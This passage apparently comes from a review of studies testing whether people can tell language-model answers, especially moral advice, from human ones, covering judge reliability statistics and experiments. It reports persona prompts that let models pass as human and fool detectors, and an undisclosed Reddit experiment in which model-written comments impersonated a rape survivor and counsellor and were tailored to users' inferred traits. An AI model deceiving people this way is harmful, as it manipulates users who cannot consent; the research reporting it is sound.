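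Judges in a Finnish study also picked up real differences between machines and people, but their mistakes about style cancelled out what they got right by other means. The researchers asked judges for a verdict and a reason after every answer. They scored each type of reason by subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the total, including undecided verdicts, so zero means no better than chance. Relying on style, most often by treating colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, scored −0.35. Looking for memories, feelings and other signs of a personal life scored 0.14, and using knowledge of language models scored 0.29, although that last result was of borderline significance. The overall score was −0.02.

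### When judges fail to beat chance

Suppose that 100 judges each give one verdict in a three-party test about ethics, and 56 are right. By the usual significance test, this isn't reliably different from guessing, but it doesn't show that people can't tell the machine from a person. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the result, runs from about 46% to 65%. The judges could be guessing, or they could be able to answer correctly nearly two times in three.

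If a machine passes whenever judges don't do significantly better than chance, passing is easier in a small experiment. With ten judges, eight could be right and the machine would still pass.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the researcher who claims there is no difference. Before collecting any data, she decides how large a difference would be too small to matter, say five percentage points. She must then rule out an accuracy of 55% or more and an accuracy of 45% or less, since judges who are reliably wrong are also telling the sources apart. With the usual 5% risk of error for each test, she needs about 860 independent verdicts to have an 80% chance of succeeding when the judges are guessing. Their accuracy in the experiment would have to fall between roughly 47.8% and 52.2%. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of verdicts, to about 3,400. Several verdicts from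 one judge, or about one conversation, aren't fully independent, so in practice she would probably need more.

The San Diego tests fall far short of this for any single machine. The 1,023 five-minute games covered six combinations of model and prompt, and the largest group had 254 games. Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its win rate wasn't significantly below 50%. By that rule, LLaMA passed with the undergraduates, who were right in 59 of 108 games. Their true accuracy could have been from 45% to 64%.

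The two researchers acknowledge that a pass of this kind depends on a null result, and they address this mainly by including ELIZA as a check. The check is useful because a test in which ELIZA also scored 50% would be worthless. But judges separate ELIZA from people by about one standard deviation or more, and an experiment that can detect a difference of that size may easily miss one of 0.2 standard deviations. Their result for GPT-4.5 doesn't have this weakness, because a win rate well above 50% is not a null result.

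Asking people to rate how human a partner seems can reveal suspicions too faint for them to answer "machine". In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants worked by text in teams of three, some of which included one or two machines. Afterwards they said whether each teammate was a person or a machine, or answered "Not sure", as they did in 16% of cases. They recognised 31.7% of the machines and wrongly labelled 27.6% of the people as machines. Sensitivity was 0.117, with a confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257. The interval just includes zero, the value expected from guessing, so the study did not show that participants could beat guessing. Yet they rated the machines slightly less human than the people, with averages of 5.10 and 5.40, and the difference was statistically clear.

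The counselling study goes further and calls its machine transcripts "almost indistinguishable" from human ones, partly because d′ was below 1 for both models. That threshold is lenient, since ELIZA scored about 1 in the five-minute San Diego games. The calculated values of d′ are much lower, about 0.15 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.23 for its smaller model Gemma, but these estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Gemma includes both no difference from human therapists and odds of being taken for a machine more than twice as high as theirs.

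### Many weak verdicts

A group can reliably identify a machine that each member alone can barely tell from a person. Suppose that a machine and a human adviser both post moral advice on a forum, and that each reader has a 55% chance of correctly saying which is the machine. If 101 readers judge independently and the majority decides, the verdict will be right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 readers, it will be right more than 99% of the time. The mathematician Condorcet worked out this effect for juries in the eighteenth century.

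A simple majority vote doesn't work if the judges share a leaning. At the rates in Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, if 101 judges questioned the same hidden partner, about 68 would judge a person to be human, and about 55 would judge GPT-4 to be human. The majority would nearly always be right about the person and usually wrong about GPT-4. But because the person tends to get a larger majority, a researcher who required at least 61 votes before accepting a partner as human would be right about nine times in ten with either kind of partner. This assumes that every person seems equally human. Real people vary, and a particularly stiff or formal one might well fall short of 61.

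Independence is also a strong assumption, because judges who use the same cue make the same mistakes. If the readers' 55% accuracy came from some pairs of advisers that everybody got right and others that everybody got wrong, the majority would be right about 55% of pairs, however many readers took part. If the shared cue usually misleads, adding judges makes the verdict worse. In San Diego, a judge facing GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt was right 27% of the time. A majority vote of eleven such judges would be right about 5% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 almost never.

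## How the reliability of judges is assessed

Researchers assess judges' reliability separately from their accuracy because judges who rely on the same misleading cue can agree with one another and still be wrong, as most of them were about GPT-4.5 in San Diego. Reliability has two parts: agreement, which is how often two judges reach the same verdict on the same conversation, and consistency, which is how often one judge repeats her verdict when she sees the conversation again. A judge who answers "human" every time is perfectly consistent, though she can't tell a machine from a person at all. Researchers also check calibration, which is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often she is right.

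### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two judges read the same 100 transcripts and reach the same verdict on 70 of them. That sounds high, but two people tossing coins would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa (κ), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each judge says "machine" half the time, both would say "machine" by chance in 25% of cases (0.5 × 0.5) and both would say "human" in another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. With observed agreement of 70%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means the judges' agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

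Agreement on the same 70 transcripts would be much weaker evidence of reliability if both judges had called 80% of the partners human. Chance agreement would then be 68%, and kappa only about 0.06. Researchers often call kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but these labels are only conventions.

Kappa doesn't measure how often the judges are right. When two judges disagree about whether a partner is a machine, exactly one of them is right, so the 30 disagreements in the example contain 30 right verdicts and 30 wrong ones. With the same kappa of 0.40, the judges' average accuracy is 85% if they are right about all 70 transcripts on which they agree, and 15% if they are wrong about all 70.

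In the extreme case, every judge treats typing errors as the sign of a person, but the machine makes typing errors and the people type carefully. All the judges then mistake the machine for a person and the people for machines, so kappa is 1 even though accuracy is zero.

Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) reported a milder version of this in *Judging the Judges*. They had students question a single hidden partner for up to five minutes, then asked 50 other students to read 50 of the transcripts each. In one condition, they prompted GPT-4o to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes. The readers judged it human 84% of the time, compared with 73% for real people.

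Readers and live judges gave the same verdict on 68% of the transcripts. If their verdicts had depended only on whether the partner was a person or a machine, their accuracy rates would have produced agreement of about 54%. The additional agreement presumably came from cues that both groups used, whether helpful or misleading. Typos are one such cue. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), earlier research found that readers also take personal pronouns such as "I" and "my" as a sign of a human author, though a language model can use them just as easily.

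### Consistency and confidence

A researcher can measure a judge's consistency by showing her the same transcripts again a few weeks later and calculating kappa between her first and second verdicts. Low consistency limits how accurate she can be. If her errors on the two occasions are independent, a judge who repeats her verdict on 68% of transcripts can be right at most 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This check works only with transcripts, because a judge can't have the same live conversation twice.

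Repeating a judgement is less informative when the judge is a program than when it is a person. Rathi and colleagues set GPT-4o to choose the most likely next word every time, which makes its verdicts almost perfectly repeatable, but it was right only 49% of the time. Changing the transcript's layout, or the order of the two partners in a three-party test, would better test whether its verdicts are stable.

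A well-calibrated judge who says she is 70% sure is right in about 70% of those cases. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, judges who took GPT-4 for a person were 73% sure on average. This doesn't prove that they were overconfident, because the average leaves out the judges who correctly called a real person human. In an even mix of people and GPT-4, a "human" verdict would have been right about 55% of the time. If judges were as sure about the real people as about GPT-4, their confidence was about 18 percentage points too high.

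The Finnish judges in *Cultural Competence in Context* could answer "undecided" after each reply. They chose this in 24% of all their assessments but in only 8% of their final ones. When they named a partner, they were right 49% of the time overall and 52% of the time at the end. They became more willing to decide without becoming noticeably more accurate, although some may have felt that they had to choose.

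The Brier score penalises this kind of overconfidence. It is the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower scores are better. A judge who is always 90% sure but right only half the time scores 0.41, while one who is guessing and always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges' own estimates of their accuracy are no substitute for measuring it. In Rathi's experiment, the readers' estimates did not predict their actual accuracy.

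### Which judges do well

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, tested whether judges, including experts on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, could tell his answers from a machine's. They gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, extra training on 15 books and 269 articles by Dennett, then put ten philosophical questions to him and to the model. They took four answers to each question from the model without picking the best ones, roughly matched the lengths of the answers and made the quotation marks and dashes uniform. Judges had to find Dennett's answer among the five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

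Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, though the researchers had expected at least 80%. Readers of a philosophy blog did almost as well, at 48%. Ordinary online participants, who were asked to pick the answer of "the actual human philosopher", scored 24%, which was not reliably better than guessing. The experts' 51% shows more skill than the same score would in a two-answer test, where the usual signal detection model predicts that equally sensitive judges would be right about 77% of the time.

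The experts did best on questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, probably because Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model mostly used surnames. But knowing Dennett's work could also mislead the experts. When asked whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs, only five chose Dennett's answer, which seemed to conflict with his early work, and 11 chose one of the model's. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current machines. The gap between experts and lay readers is also hard to interpret, because the lay readers answered a different question and mostly hadn't heard of Dennett.

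Familiarity with machine prose made a much bigger difference in a study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*. They paid nine people to read non-fiction articles and label each as human or machine-written. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing identified 57% of the machine-written articles but also mislabeled 52% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. The other five, who often used such models to write or edit, identified 93% of the machine-written articles and mislabeled 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

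The inexperienced readers treated any unusual word as a sign of a machine and correct grammar as a sign of a person. The experienced readers knew which words the models overused, and that people make more grammatical mistakes. On a five-point scale, the inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.03 and the experienced readers at 4.39, a small gap for such a large difference in skill. The experienced readers were less sure about harder articles, as good calibration requires.

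Five people are a small sample, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because they resembled a reader who had already scored well. In the live tests by Jones and Bergen and in Rathi's experiment, by contrast, judges who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate. One possible reason is that an article contains hundreds of words in the model's usual style, whereas a persona prompt asking for slang and short messages removes most of the familiar signs. People may also learn more about a model's prose by editing it every day than by asking a chatbot questions.

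Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognise machine-made text, images or voices. In 17 of them, the researchers doubted that people could beat chance, and in six they concluded that people could. In one of the six, two people who assessed applicants to a physical therapy course agreed almost perfectly about which personal statements were machine-written (κ = 0.92) and were right 97% and 99% of the time.

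Most of the studies reported only one percentage for all their judges, which can hide a few very good ones. If 95 of 100 judges are guessing and the other five are right 95% of the time, the combined figure is 52%. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found practically no difference between the scores that 1,054 people gave to human-written and machine-written news when asked about its source. That is good evidence about the average reader, but it doesn't rule out a few very good judges.

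### Transcript readers and AI judges

In Rathi's experiment, live judges were right 64% of the time and transcript readers 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is surprising because transcript readers can't choose the questions. Rathi and colleagues suggest that live judges may not know which questions would expose a machine, or that current models can withstand the questioning. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal from transcripts, which are cheaper and allow many judges to assess the same conversation. But if live judges learned to ask better questions, the results of the two methods might diverge.

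The contrast was much larger in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, October 2026), which covers 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges on three language tasks and three visual ones. An earlier version, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, describes the conversation task in detail. Judges who read finished conversations recognised 66% of the human exchanges and 47% of the machine ones, a sensitivity of about 0.34. In a separate live test, judges who questioned a person and GPT-3.5 through a phone app were right every time.

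Live questioning is only one possible reason for that perfect score. Some of GPT-3.5's replies were refusals that identified it as a program, and the replies still differed in length and speed. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the live test with a version of LLaMA without safeguards, the judges made mistakes. Rathi's comparison is the fairer one, because the readers judged the same conversations and came from the same pool of students.

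Most of Zhang's AI judges were simple programs that learned from labelled examples to separate human answers from machine ones. From a single sentence, such a program recognised 65% of the human and 67% of the machine contributions, which was better than people who had read the whole conversation. But the program had received far more training. When the researchers cut its training to the few examples on which people had received feedback, it did about as well as people did. BlenderBot, an older chatbot, was the hardest machine for people to detect but the easiest for the program.

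General-purpose language models have had mixed results as judges. GPT-4o's sensitivity to the difference between humans and machines was about 0.7, roughly the same as the readers'. Rathi and colleagues concluded from its 49% accuracy that it was less sensitive than people, but its verdicts don't really support this. It called 92% of the people human but also 75% of the machines, and because nearly two-thirds of the transcripts came from machines, its tendency to answer "human" greatly lowered its accuracy.

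Other low scores call for the same caution, because accuracy alone can't show whether a judge fails to detect the difference between people and machines or detects it but sets its cut-off badly. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine AI judges of spoken dialogues averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 73% for people, and several of them called most of the dialogues human. The AI examiners in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* were right 47% of the time in group chats.

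Newer models do better, though not against every kind of machine. On the San Diego transcripts in *Inverse Turing Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, compared with 55% for the original human judges on the same pairs. Giving the machine being judged a persona prompt reduced Opus's accuracy from 96% to 59% and GPT-5.5's from 93% to 58%. The detector GPTZero did well against personas but was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, which both language models always recognised. An AI judge therefore needs to be tested on the kind of machine it will judge.

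Even a very accurate AI judge can't replace human judges when the question is whether people can tell a machine from a person. Agreement with the live human judges, measured by kappa, was 0.20 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for the student readers. A program that is right more often than people may agree with them even less, because it detects things they miss.

### Moral quality has no answer key

A researcher can use her records to check whether a judge correctly identified which transcripts came from a machine. No record shows which of two answers about the mother with dementia is morally better, even if one of them is. People who believe in objective moral truths also have no independent list of them to mark the judges against.

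A panel of ethicists could supply a list of correct answers, but the researcher would then be measuring agreement with the panel, and someone would still have to show that the panel was right. Agreement among the panel's members would not show this, because a panel of plantation owners in 1800 would probably have agreed almost perfectly that slavery was acceptable.

If two judges often disagree about whether the source is a person or a machine, at least one of them is often wrong. But judges who disagree about ethics may both have thought carefully, as when one puts honesty first in the dementia case and the other puts kindness first. A researcher who discards judges because they disagree with the rest may be excluding a minority moral view.

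A researcher can check whether judges' verdicts change with features unrelated to moral quality. For example, she could show the same pair of answers to two groups of judges, but add typing errors to the first answer for one group. If 60% of judges prefer the first answer without the errors and only 45% prefer it with them, the errors have lowered its share by 15 percentage points, though the advice is the same.

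*A moral Turing test*, a set of experiments listed among Google DeepMind's publications, suggests that judges often fail checks of their reliability. Participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and said how far they agreed with it. They agreed less with justifications they believed came from a machine, whatever the true source. Length, typos and first-person pronouns influenced both their guesses and their agreement. Typos can be good evidence of who wrote a justification, so a judge may be right to use them when guessing its source but wrong to let them affect her rating of its morality.

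Deciding which features are irrelevant can itself require a moral judgement. Participants in the same experiments also tended to disagree with justifications that weighed costs against benefits. The researchers suggest that people may expect a machine to reason this way. If so, their disagreement is partly prejudice. But a Kantian may object to adding up lives whether a person or a machine does it. Checks can safely vary the order of the answers and their spelling, but not their reasoning. Passing these checks doesn't make someone a good judge, because a person who always prefers the crueller answer could also pass them.

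### Screening, control items and analysis by judge

Screening must first establish that the judge is a person working unaided. If someone pastes the transcript into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the chatbot becomes the judge. Xu and Malkin warn that language models can pass ordinary attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box, arguably better than people can. Keystroke records are also useful for detecting AI use. Explicitly asking judges not to use AI may help too, since Xu and Malkin found no sign of AI use among the 50 Prolific workers they had asked to avoid it.

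In the same study, two researchers rated by eye how likely each survey answer was to be AI-written, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that suits rating scales. Nobody knew which answers came from a chatbot, so even perfect agreement couldn't have shown that the two were right.

Researchers should set the rules for excluding judges before the test, and those rules shouldn't depend on the judges' verdicts about the real items. Schwitzgebel and colleagues excluded people who finished implausibly fast, and promised the ordinary participants an extra dollar for getting at least three of five right. Excluding people for wrong answers would bias the result. If 100 judges guess on ten items each and the researcher drops everyone with fewer than five right, those who remain will average about 60%.

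Control items are cases for which the researcher already knows what an attentive judge should say. ELIZA is the usual one, and Rathi's readers recognised it 88% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used several, including some in a task about eye movements. In 82% of cases, judges spotted an absurd pattern in which the gaze never left one point. But their accuracy was only 50% when the researchers laid the same eye movements over different pictures. A machine may therefore have gone undetected in that task because judges couldn't read eye movements.

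A test about ethics needs harder controls than ELIZA, such as a current model without a persona prompt and answers that people wrote under supervision. For ratings of moral quality, the researcher can include an answer that almost nobody could defend, such as advice to hit the mother until she stops asking. This identifies judges who aren't reading or who rate at random, though it can't show who is right about the difficult cases. The researcher can also repeat a few pairs later in the session, with the answers in the opposite order, to measure the judges' consistency.

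Finally, the researcher should report results for each judge. One of Russell's five experienced readers caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a later OpenAI model. This reader had come to treat contractions and slang as marks of a human author. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the signs that the experts looked for, the same reader caught none of its articles, while the other four caught between 87% and 100%. The average for all five, 74%, hides this difference.

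High scores can also be due to luck. If 100 judges guess on ten items each, five or six of them will probably get at least eight right, so the researcher has to test high scorers again on new material. In the main analysis, she can use a multilevel model, which estimates separately how much judges differ and how much conversations differ. This avoids counting fifty verdicts from one student as the verdicts of fifty people, and keeps one unusually robotic human partner from determining the result.

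## Experiments on moral questions

When a machine answers moral questions in its usual style, people can tell its answers from a person's more often than not. In two experiments, they were right between 64% and 71% of the time. The machines were OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, and nobody had told them to pass as human. When researchers rewrote one model's answers to look more like people's, accuracy fell below 60%. However, judges asked which answer was better often chose the machine's, even over a professional ethicist's.

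### Ten pairs of explanations

Aharoni and colleagues used ten short cases. Five describe a moral wrong, such as a man robbing a stranger at gunpoint for drug money, and five describe an act that breaks only a social convention, such as a man wearing a skirt to the office. The students and GPT-4 had each explained in a few sentences why the act was or wasn't wrong. On the robbery, the student wrote that the man had "robbed a hard-working person of their money just to feed his addiction". GPT-4 called the threat "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy". Both condemned the robbery, so judges were comparing explanations rather than verdicts.

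The paper's abstract lists 299 judges, but the results come from 286. Of the 363 people who agreed to take part, 299 finished the survey, and the researchers excluded 13 of those for failing an attention or comprehension check.

In the first stage, before they knew that a machine was involved, judges answered ten questions about each pair, such as which writer was more virtuous or more intelligent, with the option of no preference. GPT-4 did better than the student on seven of the ten questions, and its lead was larger for intellect than for character. On average, judges chose GPT-4 as more intelligent in about three more pairs than they chose the student, which was its largest lead. The lead was 2.4 pairs for rationality and 2.1 for agreement with the answer, but only 1.2 for virtue and 1.1 for being the better person. GPT-4 and the student tied on compassion, and the differences in bias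 and emotion were not significant. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative moral Turing test.

The researchers had predicted that judges would then fail to identify the machine's answers, but the results for the ten cases contradicted this.

| Act | Kind of rule broken | Judges who found the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Tried on a shirt in a store | convention | 82% |
| Wore a T-shirt at a funeral | convention | 81% |
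| Robbed a man at gunpoint | moral | 79% |
| Charged a credit card | moral | 77% |
| Hit a pizza boy | moral | 75% |
| Ate with fingers at a restaurant | convention | 72% |
| Wore a skirt to the office | convention | 66% |
| Ate in the boss's office | convention | 62% |
| Shot a dog | moral | 59% |
| Set a fire | moral | 58% |

Judges were right 71% of the time on average, which the forced-choice formula converts to a sensitivity of about 0.8. Four in five judges were right about at least six of the ten pairs, compared with fewer than two in five if everybody had guessed. Nine of the ten results were significantly above chance. The tenth, for the fire, had a p-value of 0.008 and missed the threshold of 0.005, which the researchers had made stricter to allow for running ten tests. This miss is hardly evidence that judges were guessing about the fire.

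The 71% figure is less certain as an estimate for other moral questions. The study had many judges but only ten cases, GPT-4 answered each case only once, and the results varied a good deal from case to case. If the ten are treated as a sample of similar cases, the 95% confidence interval for average accuracy is about 64% to 78%. That range does not apply to harder cases, such as whether to keep telling a mother with dementia that her husband is dead.

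Aharoni's team suggest that judges may have identified GPT-4 because its answers were too good. Their figures offer this explanation little support. GPT-4's lead in quality was larger for moral wrongs than for breaches of convention, so judges who used quality as a clue should have identified it more easily in the moral cases. Judges were slightly less accurate in those cases, at 70% against 73% for breaches of convention. However, there were only five cases of each kind, so other differences between the cases could have hidden an effect of quality.

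In their explanations, the judges cited style as well as substance. 70% named word choice, 70% named length, and 68% described the machine's answer at least once as more rational or less emotional than the student's. But they gave these reasons after learning that one answer in each pair came from a machine, and people are often poor at reporting what influenced them. Judges who had recently used language models more often were no more accurate than the rest, and age, education and political outlook made no significant difference.

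### Sixty scenarios and a rewritten machine

*A moral Turing test*, which Basile Garcia, Crystal Qian and Stefano Palminteri published in August 2026, covers many more cases. It uses 60 scenarios from earlier work in moral psychology. Some involve no moral problem, for example deciding whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others are "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to turn a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. In "personal" dilemmas the harm is more direct, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

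Thirty people answered every scenario with a yes or no and a written justification. Two GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did the same, 30 times each. New judges then read about 45 answers each, one at a time, roughly half of them from a machine. For each answer, they said whether a person or an AI had written it and whether they agreed with its verdict and reasoning. They earned a small bonus for every source they identified correctly.

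Judges were right 64% of the time when the machine was davinci-002 and 71% when it was davinci-003. The average in Aharoni's experiment was also 71%, but the same score represents more skill here because these judges saw one answer at a time and couldn't compare it with another. If they favoured neither verdict, their sensitivity was about 0.7 for the older model and 1.1 for the newer one. The newer model was easier to recognise, apparently because it was more pedantic and repetitive.

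The project's emphasis changed after Garcia and colleagues' 2024 preprint, which was mainly about whether people and language models make similar moral judgements. The abstract of a later version, *A Moral Turing Test to assess How Subjective Belief and Objective Source*, says that accuracy stayed below 70%. The published abstract says below 75%, which fits the 71% for davinci-003.

Neither experiment gives much reason to think that moral content in itself makes a machine easier or harder to identify. With davinci-003, judges were more accurate on the moral scenarios than on the non-moral ones. With davinci-002, the type of scenario made no significant difference. In Aharoni's experiment, judges did slightly worse on moral wrongs than on breaches of convention.

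Some of the clues had nothing to do with morality. The scenarios asked whether an action was "appropriate", and judges noticed that the models tended to repeat that word in their answers. Judges also took long answers without typing errors as signs of a machine, and the word "I" as a sign of a person. All of these cues were helpful, because the models did write longer answers, made fewer errors and used the first person less.

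Garcia, Qian and Palminteri then removed several of the cues. They had davinci-003 rewrite davinci-002's justifications in simple language, keep them under 120 characters and occasionally misspell a word. Each prompt included three real human justifications as examples of phrasing and length. The rewritten answers no longer differed significantly from people's in length or number of typing errors. Accuracy among 77 new judges dropped below 60% but remained above chance. These judges still treated typing errors as a sign of a human writer, which no longer helped, and still used the first person as a clue.

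Judges also used the reasoning in the answers to identify the machine. In the rewritten answers, words that suggest a weighing of costs and benefits, such as "save" and "sacrificing", indicated a machine, and judges interpreted them that way. Yet neither model was more utilitarian than the human participants, and davinci-003 was less willing than they were to endorse sacrificing one person for several in personal dilemmas. A judge who inferred from these words that the machine was more willing to make that sacrifice would have identified the source correctly but misunderstood its moral position.

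Judges agreed more with people's answers to the non-moral scenarios but more with the machine's answers to the personal dilemmas, though the second difference was significant only for davinci-003. Garcia and his colleagues also sorted the answers by who the judges thought had written them. In all three types of scenario, judges agreed less with answers they attributed to a machine, on average across the two models. So in the personal dilemmas, judges tended to prefer the machine's answers but to think a person had written the answers they agreed with.

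The researchers explain this as favouritism towards one's own group. That may be right, but the judges gave both verdicts about the same answer, so the influence could also run the other way. A judge who finds an answer repugnant may therefore decide that no human wrote it. In their Wharton experiment, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch avoided this problem by choosing at random which participants saw the sources named. Naming the sources favoured the human expert by only about seven percentage points, so the prejudice against machines is real but modest.

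Another claim in the published abstract is that length, typing errors and first-person pronouns influenced agreement as well as guesses. In the results, however, length and typing errors affected judges' guesses about who wrote an answer but had no detectable direct effect on agreement, and first-person wording affected agreement only in the rewritten answers.

### A machine against a newspaper ethicist

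In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues set a higher standard for moral advice than undergraduates and online volunteers by comparing GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from his column, The Ethicist. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 online judges rated the machine's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports no significant difference in ratings for nuance. Many of the judges recognised which advice came from the machine, so GPT-4o, like GPT-4 when compared with the students, passed the comparative test but was not taken for a human.

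Meincke and colleagues point out that this comparison may be flawed. GPT-4o's training data overlaps in time with the columns in the study, so it may include some of Appiah's published replies. Their own experiment avoided this overlap, included judges with more relevant training, and produced more modest results.

Some of the Wharton judges saw one reply at a time and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. On average, they rated GPT-4's replies 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with a confidence interval from 0.26 points lower to 0.48 points higher. That rules out a large advantage for Appiah, at least in perceived usefulness. Other judges saw both replies and had to choose one. Online participants preferred GPT-4's in 59.6% of cases, but business students did so in only 51.3%. The estimate for the ethics experts was 55.5%, with an interval from roughly 34% to 75%, so they may have shared the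 online participants' preference or preferred Appiah by almost two to one.

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own magazine, reported that people who saw both replies "could not tell the difference between the AI and human responses". The experiment did not test whether they could, because the judges said only which reply was more useful. They could have split evenly on usefulness even if they had recognised Appiah's reply every time.

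Another objection concerns the preferences themselves. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that a columnist may think hard about a dilemma and reach a conclusion that a casual reader finds difficult to accept. If the reader marks him down for it, the low rating reflects her haste as much as the quality of his advice. Appiah offered a related explanation in an email to the Wharton researchers, who report that he attributed the result to the machine's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" that it had found through its broad training. Advice close to the average opinion will suit more readers than advice that challenges it, whether or not it is better.

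The experts' choices could have helped test the two explanations. If GPT-4 did well mainly because its answers matched what people already half believed, its lead should be smaller among experts, who are used to defending unpopular conclusions. But eleven experts were too few to show whether it was.

In four of the 20 dilemmas, against the general trend, people who had read the machine's advice were less likely to prefer the machine than people who had not yet seen any advice. These questions carried little emotion, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear or pay admission to a Confederate historical site. Appiah told the reader plainly what to do, whereas GPT-4's replies were more abstract. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and four cases can't establish it, but it is a plausible limit on the appeal of machine advice, since people asking such questions probably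 want a direct answer.

### How much of the preference is style?

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni's team in the same journal, attributes the machine's higher ratings to its writing style. If that is correct, judges who called GPT-4 more virtuous were responding to its polished prose, and the comparative test largely measured how well each answer was written.

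Two of the other experiments lend this some support. According to The Decoder, Dillion's team found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which could partly explain its ratings. In *A moral Turing test*, judges no longer preferred the machine's answers to personal dilemmas once the researchers had rewritten those answers in a plainer, more human style. But the rewriting also cut each justification to a sentence or two, so it may have removed some of the machine's reasons and left judges with less to agree with.

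The Wharton result is evidence that style isn't the whole explanation. GPT-4 had one of Appiah's replies to imitate, which should have reduced any advantage in style, and online participants still preferred its advice. But one sample can't make two writers equally fluent, and Meincke and colleagues say that their judges rated the advice and its delivery together.

A better test would present the student's reasons and GPT-4's reasons in both the student's prose and GPT-4's, and have judges rate all four versions. If the ratings followed the prose regardless of who supplied the reasons, the reply would be right. Reasons and prose could never be completely separated, because wording carries moral content. "A hard-working person" encourages sympathy for the victim of the robbery, while "right to safety and personal autonomy" names a principle that applies whether or not the victim works hard,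 so swapping one phrase for the other would also change the argument.

### Sixteen philosophers over three years

Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, followed the opinions of 16 philosophy scholars and students in China from 2023 to 2025. Each year these judges wrote the questions they thought would best separate a person from a machine. Eleven philosophy professors supplied the human answers. The machine answers came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in the first year, GPT-4 in the second and GPT-4.5 in the third. The judges then rated the unlabelled answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities they had chosen together.

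In 2023 the machine averaged 2.85 and the professors 3.45. In 2024 the scores were almost level, at 3.75 and 3.82. In 2025 the machine led by 4.35 to 3.91 and scored higher on every quality, including philosophical depth (4.1 against 3.7) and originality (3.8 against 3.6). The machine therefore went from 0.60 points behind the professors to 0.44 ahead, with both facing the same questions and judges each year. The questions changed from year to year, so part of the rise in the machine's own scores could come from easier questions or more generous marking.

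The questions were written to tell the sources apart, but Meng and colleagues report no guesses about who wrote what, so the experiment provides less evidence than it could have about whether the judges could do so. The test also covered topics outside ethics. One sample question contrasts Kant's ethics with utilitarianism, and another applies John Rawls's theory of justice to algorithms, but others concern free will, beauty and the experience of pain. Only one of the 11 professors worked in ethics.

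The human side of the comparison also looks weak. Each professor answered one random question, so a logician could have been asked about beauty. The pay was 40 yuan a year, or about $6, whereas the Wharton team paid each of its experts $250. Philosophers writing on their own subject, with a good reason to make an effort, might have scored higher. Meng's team also reports no significance tests for the difference.

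In yearly interviews, the same judges grew more sceptical of the machine even as they gave its answers higher marks. By 2025 they said it was incapable in principle of original thought, though they had unknowingly rated it slightly more original than the professors. Meng's team treat this as a paradox and suspect that the rating scheme missed what philosophers value most. Another possibility is that the interviews and the ratings tested different things, since a judge rating one finished answer cannot challenge it and see how the model responds. One judge complained that when he countered a model's argument for free will, it repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory, and showed no sign of feeling the pressure that changes a scholar's mind.

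### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

A field experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich came closer to real argument. It took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, often on a moral or political question, and give a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models, without telling the forum's users or moderators. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For others, a second model predicted the poster's age, sex and politics from earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to that person.

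In a draft paper, the researchers reported that these comments earned deltas three to six times as often as comments by people. They also wrote that no user had raised the concern that a machine might have written them. If nobody noticed in over a thousand arguments, that would be strong evidence that people can't recognise a machine when they aren't looking for one.

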